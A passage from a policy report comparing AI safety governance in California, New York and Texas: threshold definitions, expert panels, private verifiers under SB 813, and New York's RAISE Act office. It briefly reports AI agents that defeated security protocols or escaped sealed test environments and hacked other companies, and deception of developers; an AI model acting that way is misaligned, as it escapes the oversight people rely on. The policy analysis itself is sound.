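- A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The definition should capture developers with ample resources.

The department must consider technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It should favor definitions that let developers easily tell whether the law will apply to them, if possible before they train or release a model, and that let others check the answer.

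These practical factors favour the existing measures. A developer can plan how many operations to use and already knows last year's revenue, but it can fully test a model's capabilities only after training it. The Assembly committee still expected the department to be free to recommend criteria based on capabilities, since training is becoming more efficient and computing power may stop being a good proxy for danger. A test that tracked danger more closely would probably be harder to apply in advance.

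One way around this is to combine the two measures. In its comments on the working group's draft, LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, recommended that legislators use computing power as a first filter and add evaluations of capability. Developers below the threshold would know at once that the law did not apply to them. The second test could then be more exact, because far fewer companies would need to take it. However, the filter would still miss a dangerous model built with little computing power.

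The department has less freedom over company size. The working group warned against thresholds based on the developer because small firms can build influential and risky models, as it thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. The trade associations quoted this warning in their letter on SB 53. But the department's instructions assume that a separate category of well-resourced developers will remain, so the department could more easily recommend changing the sum or the measure of resources than dropping the category.

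The department must take account of similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations and guidance. It must also align with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of the California act, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The duty to align does not cover federal guidance, so a White House memo or a NIST document could inform the department's advice without binding it.

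The 10^26 figure matches one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress has not enacted a replacement. If it passed a bill such as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with a narrower definition, the department would have to recommend that definition unless doing so would undermine the California act. This would spare companies from working under two definitions, but it would give Congress and federal agencies considerable influence over California's advice.

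The report goes to the Legislature, which does not have to respond. A company would find it hard to challenge the recommendations in court because they have no legal effect.

### The first review

The department collected views through an online form with a field for each definition and another for other comments. Any person or organisation could use the form, and the department ran information sessions on how to complete it. The department said it would review only comments submitted through the form before 1 June 2026.

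The department's privacy notice allowed it to publish all the responses with respondents' names. This would let outsiders compare what each company asked for with what the department recommended. But because responses could be published, the department told respondents not to include confidential or proprietary information. Some of the most useful evidence, such as how many operations a developer's latest model took to train, is often confidential.

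While the bills were still before the Legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked for a test based on a model's risk, whatever the size of the developer. They also wanted the law to make clear that the original developer is not responsible once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified its model. Anthropic liked the focus on large companies and thought smaller ones should be spared the burden because they are less likely to build powerful models. Either position could be right, but neither is disinterested. Anthropic would gain from a rule that also bound its largest rivals, and the associations' members include companies that the $500 million line brings under the law.

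Less is public about who does the work, as the department's page gives a shared email address and names no officials. Section 22757.14 creates no expert panel and adds no conflict-of-interest rule to the state's general ethics laws, whereas SB 1047 would have required a mix of expertise on its board and banned financial interests. The department can collect opinions without technical staff, but it needs them to judge whether a company's claim about training costs is true.

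People who could advise the department often change employers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. Cuéllar, a co-author, has since moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served on the report's advisory group, has gone to OpenAI. Another co-author, Michael Chen, now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under the law. These moves suggest that the department will have trouble finding advisers who have never worked for a covered company and never will, though they do not show that anyone's earlier advice was biased.

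In August 2026, five months before the deadline, California's official register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. When the report arrives, legislators will read it alongside the plans for mandatory safety standards that the Governor of California published in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

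### Nineteen months

Even if legislators accept the department's first recommendations, a new definition will take a long time to apply. Most California statutes take effect on 1 January of the year after they are enacted. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it applied from 1 January 2026 (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). If the Legislature passes an ordinary bill in 2027, the new definition will take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking public input and the same day its second yearly report is due.

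The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs would fall about 58-fold (13^(19/12)) in the 19 months between the department closing its form and the new definition taking effect, so a task that cost $58 at the start would cost about $1 at the end.

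An urgency statute would shorten the wait because it takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house and a statement of why the state needs it immediately to protect public peace, health or safety. The table applies Epoch's rate to several routes. The first is the yearly regulation in the vetoed SB 1047, assuming that the agency met its deadline, the board approved promptly and the evidence closed on the same date.

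| Route | Takes effect | Months after 1 June 2026 | Fall in cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation on SB 1047's timetable | 1 January 2027 | 7 | about 4-fold |
| Urgency statute signed in spring | 1 April 2027 | 10 | about 8-fold |
| Urgency statute signed in summer | 1 July 2027 | 13 | about 16-fold |
| Ordinary statute | 1 January 2028 | 19 | about 58-fold |

An urgency statute signed on 1 April would thus save nine months. It would not shorten the seven months between the close of public input and the report's deadline, though the department may report early and legislators need not wait for it. The larger obstacle is the two-thirds vote an urgency bill needs. Fourteen of the 40 senators, or 27 of the 80 Assembly members, could block the bill by withholding their votes, so opponents would have more bargaining power than over an ordinary bill. Two-thirds is possible, since the Senate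 passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, but that was before the heaviest lobbying.

Epoch's 58-fold estimate is about the cost of running a model to answer test questions, whereas the threshold in SB 53 counts the operations used to train a model. Running costs fall for several reasons, including better chips and smaller models that match older, larger ones, and only some of these also reduce the computing power needed for training. So it does not follow that 10^26 training operations in June 2026 will be equivalent to a fifty-eighth as many by January 2028.

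Slower gains in training efficiency would still matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability fell threefold a year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in June 2026 would take about 1.8 × 10^25 by January 2028, well below the threshold. A company that had never trained a model above the threshold could then build a model with that ability without the law applying to it. The benchmark test in the first version of SB 1047 would have covered such a model automatically if it performed as well as the 2024 reference.

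None of this determines which way the department should move the threshold. If the law should cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold needs to fall as training becomes more efficient. If it should cover only the most advanced models, the threshold needs to rise as developers use more computing power. According to a projection quoted in Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, about 30 models will be above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Most of those 200 would no longer be near the frontier.

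SB 1047 required the agency to cover models that posed a significant risk of serious harm. Section 22757.14 instead requires the department to keep the definitions at the frontier, although the law is about catastrophic risk. Read literally, that points to a higher threshold, which would stop covering some companies whose models were as dangerous as those that worried legislators in 2025. The department could avoid choosing between the frontier and the level of danger by recommending a test of capability, though such a test would be somewhat more complicated and give less early notice.

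The delay matters less for the larger companies, which will probably stay above any threshold the Legislature is likely to adopt. It matters most for firms near the threshold and for those that build strong models cheaply. The department can also reduce the delay somewhat. Its deadline applied to public input, and the statute requires it to assess recent evidence, so its staff can consider what happened after 1 June.

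Some California politicians now want a much faster procedure. On 7 December 2026, state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A bill from Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to AI that improves itself. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter, as Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports. The bill would apply to the five fastest-moving developers, and that ranking would not go out of date as a fixed number of operations does. However, someone would have to decide how to measure speed, and a company ranked sixth would have reason to dispute the method.

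## California's expert panels and private AI verifiers

The Department of Technology advises legislators every year, and Governor Newsom has twice convened temporary groups of outside experts to recommend larger changes to California's AI law. Their advice had no legal force until legislators acted on it. The first group helped to shape SB 53. The second reported in November 2026, two months after Newsom signed SB 813, which gives private organisations an official role in verifying AI systems.

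### The 2025 working group

Li, Chayes and Cuéllar's group finished its work less than nine months after the veto of SB 1047. It published a draft in March 2025, received comments from LawAI and others, and issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June.

According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the draft asked legislators to make companies disclose risks and vulnerabilities, to establish independent evaluation of models, to protect whistleblowers, and to consider whether the government needed a system for learning about harmful models. SB 53 covers all of these except independent evaluation. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and companies to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and it protects employees who report dangers.

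An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols, with the results going to the Attorney General, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Wiener removed the audits in the same September 2025 amendments that took away the Attorney General's power over the definitions. The law Newsom signed therefore relies on what companies report about themselves, backed by fines.

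The group was probably influential partly because Newsom had commissioned it. He had just vetoed one AI safety bill, and legislators could expect him to be more receptive to the next one if they based it on his own experts' findings.

### The 2026 advisers

Newsom issued a second call for advice on 18 September 2026. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. The order convened a group to recommend updates to the state's safety laws and to advise on how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier had included this "kill switch".

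Five days later Newsom named four advisers, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026):

- Jason Goldman, who led product work at Google and Twitter in their early years and was later the White House's first chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and on new designs for regulation
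- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute

The 2026 report came out on 18 November, eight weeks after Newsom named the four advisers, which left little time for the kind of public comment the 2025 group took on its draft. The 2025 group published its own report, but the Government Operations Agency, which answers to the governor, developed the 2026 one in consultation with the advisers and the Office of Emergency Services. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which judgements are the advisers' and which are the administration's. The biographies published by the governor's office list no current job at an AI developer for any of the advisers, so political influence on the report is more obvious than industry influence.

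The recommendations go well beyond SB 53, under which each large developer writes its own safety framework. According to the Governor of California, the report proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and prepare verified protocols for containing their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

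By early December 2026 none of this was law. Newsom's term ends in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Bonta and Senator Becker announced on 7 December, takes up the cap on self-improvement. It would impose the quarterly limits on computing power and make developers wait before using a new model internally to train others. Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide computing power between safety and new capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports, according to Focal News. Bonta is sponsoring the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

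The bill would cover only five companies, while the report called for baseline standards for every AI company. The wider package that lawmakers introduced that day also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU.

The second panel worked about four times as fast as the first, but its advice may take just as long to become binding, because faster expert work doesn't change the legislative calendar. SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto that led to the 2025 group. If the Legislature turns the 2026 recommendations into an ordinary statute next year, that statute will take effect on 1 January 2028, a little over 15 months after Newsom's order.

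### How SB 813 changed

SB 813 addresses who should check AI companies from outside, a question SB 53 left open. Senator Jerry McNerney of Pleasanton wrote the bill, and the advocacy group Fathom was its sponsor, the outside organisation that promoted it. The bill changed more than almost any other California AI bill before Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes digests of an early version under which the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have submitted a plan for keeping risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting beyond human control at an acceptable level, and would then have certified models under that plan. Private organisations would have written most of the standard for the resulting safe harbour. If a certified model later injured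 somebody or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

McNerney then dropped the presumption and replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission, which would have designated "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). At first the IVOs would still have worked from their own plans. By June 2026 the commission was to write two standards itself. The minimum standard would have tested whether a system met California law, and the advanced standard would have tested whether it went substantially further.

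The governor would have appointed five of the commission's seven members, including one from a larger AI business and one from a smaller one. Encode wanted the Legislature to appoint some of them, and McNerney agreed to give one appointment each to the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough to write standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's rulemaking procedure. The committee's staff suggested giving the commission more staff or having working groups draft the standards.

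In August legislators removed the commission from the bill, kept the working groups, and gave the commission's remaining duties to the Government Operations Agency. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, and it approved the final one 37 to 0. The Chamber had made a substantive argument against the commission, whereas the committee recorded none against the Attorney General's power in SB 53.

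| Version | Who approves verifiers | Who writes the standards | What a developer gains in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | Attorney General | Private organisations, in their own plans | A presumption of reasonable care |
| First commission version | State commission | Private organisations, in their own plans | Nothing |
| June 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, on the commission's criteria | State commission | Nothing (a July amendment made audits relevant evidence) |
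| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Mostly the verifiers, drawing on existing standards | Relevant evidence |

### What the enacted law requires

By 1 January 2028, the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to develop application requirements and selection criteria for IVOs, and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. It does not require the agency to designate an IVO by then. Newsom's September order told agencies to speed up the work, so the first designations could come sooner. Each IVO reports to the agency and the Legislature once a year, starting no earlier than 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes until the deadline, the first report will arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

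An applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency must consider existing standards from governments, standards bodies, auditors and AI companies, and must convene working groups on which standards and criteria to use. Although the act refers to standards "identified" under it, it never requires the agency to write any. In practice, the state will judge whether verifiers are competent and mostly leave the choice of tests to them.

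The conflict-of-interest terms take the form of things the agency must consider:

- whether the verifier identifies and manages conflicts, and keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement;
- whether it accepts payment only on permitted terms (a company may pay for its own assessment at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result);
- whether it is free of operational or management dependence on the company and of the company's control over its conclusions.

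A verifier must also disclose in its yearly report any relevant change in its governance or funding. The act does not limit how much of a verifier's income comes from one client, require companies to change verifiers periodically, or restrict a verifier's staff from joining a company they have assessed. The agency could add these rules to its criteria.

The scheme imposes few legal constraints on AI companies. No company has to hire an IVO, and none is liable merely for departing from a standard under the act. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Companies would also have a practical reason to get audited if customers or insurers started asking for it, though the act does not require them to ask.

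AB 1405, which Newsom signed with SB 813, creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chairs the committee that amended SB 813. SB 813 instead concerns expertise in assessing risk, and an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. The two categories still overlap awkwardly, because SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor and an AI auditor as someone who carries out compliance audits.

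Four trade associations, including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. They said AI auditing was a "virtually non-existent" field with no settled procedures or professional rules, and they wanted certified auditors who would face consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee took this as evidence that a framework for deciding who may audit was missing, and the two laws are an attempt to supply one.

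### The argument from speed

McNerney argued for SB 813 on the grounds that independent experts could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said that technical requirements written into a statute risk becoming obsolete before anyone applies them. Its letter supported the version of the bill with a state commission. The argument is stronger for the enacted text, which lets the verifiers choose the tests.

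If developers find a way to train their models to pass a common test for dangerous biological knowledge, a verifier that notices can replace the test the following week. The act does not require the Government Operations Agency to approve the change in advance. The verifier only has to describe its methods, and any changes to its application, in its next yearly report. The agency would be slower to change its own criteria for designating verifiers. Because these apply to everyone who wants a designation, California's rule against underground regulations probably requires the agency to adopt them as formal regulations, with public comment. SB 813 does not mention that rule or exempt the criteria from it. The agency must review the criteria "regularly". The wording was "at least annually" until July, when it was changed because the committee did not want the commission in a constant state of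 review.

Competition might also improve the tests. A verifier that finds a weakness in a common method can advertise a better one, and one verifier's mistake does not become part of the official standard. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, described the arrangement as the state choosing the outcomes it wants while accredited experts verify whether AI systems achieve them.

This argument has weak points. Competition needs several verifiers, and the trade associations may be right that hardly any exist. Because the scheme is voluntary, new verifiers cannot count on customers. The state also needs enough expertise to tell a good method from a poor one when a verifier applies. It has to get much of that expertise from working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Those engineers will probably object if a criterion favours one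 company, but they have less reason to object to criteria that are too easy for all the companies.

Outsiders will not always be able to see how current the tests are. A verifier may redact its yearly report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety if it describes what it removed. Redaction is sometimes justified, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test.

### Who pays the verifier

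The main objection is that companies can capture verifiers they choose and pay. SB 813 forbids only the crudest form of capture, a fee that depends on the result.

A verifier might earn $5 million a year, $2 million of it from one developer. The act allows this because the fee is fixed in advance at the market rate. If the verifier reports that the developer's newest model is unsafe, it still receives its $2 million for this year. But both sides understand, without discussing it, that the developer can hire another verifier next year, and that this one would then lose 40 per cent of its income.

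Competition among verifiers makes the problem worse when the companies being tested are the only customers, because they can choose the verifier with the easiest test. Competition helps when someone else relies on the verdict. A hospital buying software, for example, would want to know which verifiers are strict, so a developer selling to hospitals would gain from hiring a strict one.

SB 813 arguably became less prone to capture as it lost legal force. Under the early version, certification by any approved organisation would have earned the same presumption in court, so developers would have had an incentive to choose the most lenient one. Under the current version, a judge or jury can give a careless audit little weight, so a developer gains less by choosing a lenient auditor. But a careful audit is also worth less than under the early version, so fewer companies may buy one.

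Some developers want evaluators to be more independent of them than SB 813 requires. A policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, which the Assembly committee quoted at length, would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer. It also suggests funding evaluators through the government or a pool of money from several sources, so that they don't depend on any one company. The requirement would apply to Anthropic too, though a large company can bear the cost more easily than a small one.

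Access to the model matters as much as money. The committee's examples of successful AI audits mostly began with outsiders whom the company had not hired. Journalists at ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and Twitter users noticed that an image-cropping tool favoured white faces, which Twitter later confirmed. These outsiders were independent but could judge the systems only by their results. A paid verifier can ask to see much more, but SB 813 gives it no right to see anything, so its access depends on its contract with the company.

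Other proposals go further. A bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give it all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license IVOs and require large developers to retain one, with access to unredacted records. Both would give verifiers steady work and better information, but developers would still choose their own auditors, so auditors would still depend on them to renew their contracts.

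### The commission that a ballot initiative proposed

Initiative 25-0034A1, a proposed California ballot measure, would have replaced this reliance on private verifiers with a standing state regulatory commission. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated that the measure would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, depending on how many companies it covered and how the commission used its powers.

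The California AI Safety Commission would have had seven appointed members with expertise in fields such as AI safety or corporate governance. It would have set the capability threshold that helped decide which companies it regulated, so it could have revised its own coverage without new legislation. Each year it would have reviewed the companies' plans for preventing harm and decided whether to certify them. It could also have delayed some increases in AI capability, issued emergency orders and certified independent evaluators. Fines could have reached 20 per cent of a company's California revenue.

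Much of the expense would have come from hiring technical experts and carrying out investigations and enforcement. The estimate shows roughly what California would have to spend on a body able to check AI companies itself. It doesn't measure what the state saves by using private verifiers, because SB 813 requires far less of the Government Operations Agency.

The companies would have paid for the commission through registration fees, yearly assessments of up to 0.5 per cent of their California revenue, and penalties. Funding from the regulated industry can lead to capture, but a company that disliked a decision could not have stopped paying and switched to another commission.

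The initiative has not produced a commission. Two weeks after the November 2026 election, Newsom's report still presented emergency shutdown orders and mandatory outside oversight as new ideas, though the initiative would have given the state emergency powers and a permanent regulator. The governor's proposals now depend on the Legislature, which would also have to decide whether a state office or a private verifier does the checking and who pays for it.

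## New York and Texas: an office that makes rules and a council barred from binding anyone

Starting 1 January 2027, a New York state office will check the largest AI developers' safety reports, and the developers will pay for it. The office can also issue regulations. Texas created a council that may study, teach and recommend, but the statute forbids it to bind anyone.

### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she promised a new office to receive incident reports. Legislators introduced the new text on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes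 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The rewritten act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York act has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

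The reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The Attorney General brings the lawsuits and can seek penalties from large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the act but don't face these penalties.

The office can impose only small fines itself. It can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration, plus any unpaid fees. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a full year of these fines would total $365,000, or less than 0.1% of revenue. The Attorney General's larger penalties also cover a large developer's failure to file documents, so the office depends on the Attorney General when a company refuses to cooperate.

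### What the office can change by itself

The office may adopt regulations to carry out the act "as needed". It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), SB 53 gives no California agency such broad power.

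That power could matter soon. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that during 2026 several developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Under the act, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped from a test and stole another company's data might therefore not have to be reported.

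The office could arguably close this gap with a regulation requiring reports of such escapes. The regulation would have to go through notice and comment, which normally takes at least 60 days under New York's administrative procedure act, so a rule proposed in February could take effect by early summer. In an emergency, a New York agency can immediately adopt a rule that lasts up to 90 days.

The office cannot change the computing or revenue thresholds, because the statute sets them. It can only recommend changes in a yearly report, starting on 1 January 2028, a year after the California department's first report is due. If legislators agree, New York can act quickly, since an ordinary majority can pass a law that takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. The rewrite of the RAISE Act took 80 days from introduction to signature, though Hochul and the legislators had already agreed on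 its main points.

The yearly report goes to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of two committees. It must combine and anonymize incident information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The act does not require the office to publish the yearly report, and the incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Even if the yearly report becomes public, outsiders will struggle to judge whether the office's recommendations follow from what companies told it.

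Regulations expose the office to lawsuits that a purely advisory body would avoid. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's limits on indoor smoking because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The RAISE Act gives the office some protection by naming examples of what it may ask for, such as information after an incident or copies of developers' frameworks. A regulation that required developers to run a particular safety test would be easier to challenge, because the act is mainly about disclosure.

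A federal lawsuit could threaten New York's whole act. President Trump's December 2025 order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the act could be a prime target. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

### Accepting federal guidance

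The office can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard in place of New York's. It must first adopt a regulation naming the federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer then tells the office that it will use this route and sends it copies of its reports to federal authorities.

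This is incorporation by reference, but each developer chooses whether to be held to the federal standard. Guidance that is not binding under federal law would become binding on the developers that chose it, because failing to meet it would then violate New York law.

The arrangement saves companies from reporting the same incident in two formats, but it gives federal officials some influence over a state duty. Suppose New York accepted a federal guidance document with a 72-hour deadline, and the federal agency later extended the deadline to 30 days, which it could do without notice and comment. The act would require New York to revoke its acceptance, but until the state did so, a developer that met the new deadline could argue that it had complied. The office could avoid this problem by accepting only a particular version of the document. As of May 2026, Davis Polk had found no federal standard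 that New York could accept.

### Who works there and who pays

The amended act does not name the office. On 13 January 2026, a week after legislators introduced the amendment, Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within DFS to oversee the state's AI regulations, as Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) reported. DIGIT has since become the act's unnamed office. DFS announced in November that DIGIT had opened the registration required by the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

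The industry group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed the proposal for DIGIT as a source of a "clear, consistent framework". Companies often prefer one predictable regulator to several, so Tech:NYC's support is not evidence of capture.

DIGIT got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the act takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Registration opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act, led by Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from her office's Economic Justice Division. The unit will also provide technical expertise for investigations across the office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates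 unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

Gilman's background suits an office that will mostly receive and compare documents. Judging whether a developer's tests could have detected a dangerous ability takes different expertise, and the act does not require the office to hire anyone who has it. The act also sets no conflict-of-interest rules beyond the state's general ethics laws. The office reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor nominates. In February, Asrow (2026) testified as acting superintendent in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*.

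Large developers pay all of the office's operating costs pro rata, but the act does not specify the basis for their shares. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. Shares based on revenue would put most of the cost on the biggest companies. Developers therefore have reason to argue over the formula and to want a small office.

Still, as with the commission proposed in California's ballot initiative, a developer that disliked the office's conclusions could not take its money elsewhere.

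Developers can also influence the office less visibly, through the reporting schedule. Every three months, large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer may ask for a different reasonable schedule, and the office may agree. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking for less frequent summaries. If the office agreed to yearly summaries, it might not learn of a January assessment until the following January. The act does not require the office to publish these agreements or to offer one company's terms to the others. Parrillo's principled flexibility, with published reasons and equal treatment, would be a sensible safeguard.

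### The audit of New York City's hiring law

New York City has already enforced an AI law without enough technical staff. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit of the tools every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly handles matters such as consumer complaints and sick leave, has enforced the law since July 2023.

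In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that this enforcement was ineffective. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, three-quarters went to the wrong place.

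The comparison of the 32 companies is the most useful evidence because both sets of reviewers looked at the same employers. However, the 17 cases were only potential violations, and some employers might have had a good explanation. Lack of technical expertise was not the only problem. Job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so a system based on complaints would have missed most violations even with engineers on staff. Sending callers to the right department doesn't require technical expertise either.

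Braidwood (2026), chief executive of the AI company GLACIS, writes in *New York AI laws, the working playbook for April 2026* that the city was rebuilding its enforcement by April 2026.

DIGIT has an easier job in some ways. It oversees a short list of companies that must register, while the city had to find out which of its many employers used hiring software. But it will also learn of most problems from others. A developer decides whether an event meets the act's definition of an incident, and the 72 hours start only when it reaches that conclusion or learns enough to reasonably believe it. The public can also report incidents, though the office may choose not to review those reports. If nobody at DIGIT can tell a thorough risk assessment from a superficial one, it may accept both, as the city's department accepted employers that the auditors questioned.

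Few states are well staffed for this. In a November 2026 survey of state technology officials, reported by StateScoop, 75 per cent cited insufficient staffing as a major challenge and 56 per cent had no dedicated AI budget. The survey covered governments' own use of AI, but regulators would recruit from the same pool of specialists.

### The Texas council

The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council has existed in law since 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, it may not "adopt rules or promulgate guidance that is binding for any entity". It also may not interfere with or override another state agency.

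In 2024 state representative Giovanni Capriglione circulated an earlier draft of the bill, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, that would have let the council adopt rules, including standards for ethical AI development and guidelines for evaluating safety, privacy and fairness. State agencies could also have asked the council for written opinions on whether an AI system complied with Texas law.

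| | 2024 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Eight | Seven |
| Appointed by the governor | Four | Three |
| Appointed by the lieutenant governor | Two | Two |
| Appointed by the speaker of the House | Two | Two |
| Attached to | Governor's office | Department of Information Resources |
| Rules | May adopt them | May not adopt them |
| Conflict rule | No government office-holders | None |

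The changes reduced the governor's influence as well as the council's power. Under the draft, the governor would have chosen half the members, and the governor's internal auditor would also have been the council's internal auditor. The governor still appoints the chair. Members serve staggered four-year terms, and the chapter does not let the officials who appointed them dismiss them early, so they have somewhat more independence than the members of California's vetoed board would have had.

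The council's duties include evaluating possible regulatory capture, such as undue influence by technology companies or disproportionate burdens on smaller innovators. Yet the chapter would allow an employee or shareholder of an AI company to sit on the council, subject to the state's general ethics laws. Members must be Texas residents with expertise in at least one of seven fields. Because those fields include public policy and government efficiency, all seven members could qualify without any technical knowledge of AI. The council may, but need not, hire staff and set up an expert advisory board.

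Texas defines binding more narrowly than this report does. The ban clearly covers a document that imposes legal duties. It is less clear whether the ban covers a recommendation that companies follow out of caution, or one that a state agency writes into its contracts. The contract case is probably allowed, because the agency's contract would create the duty.

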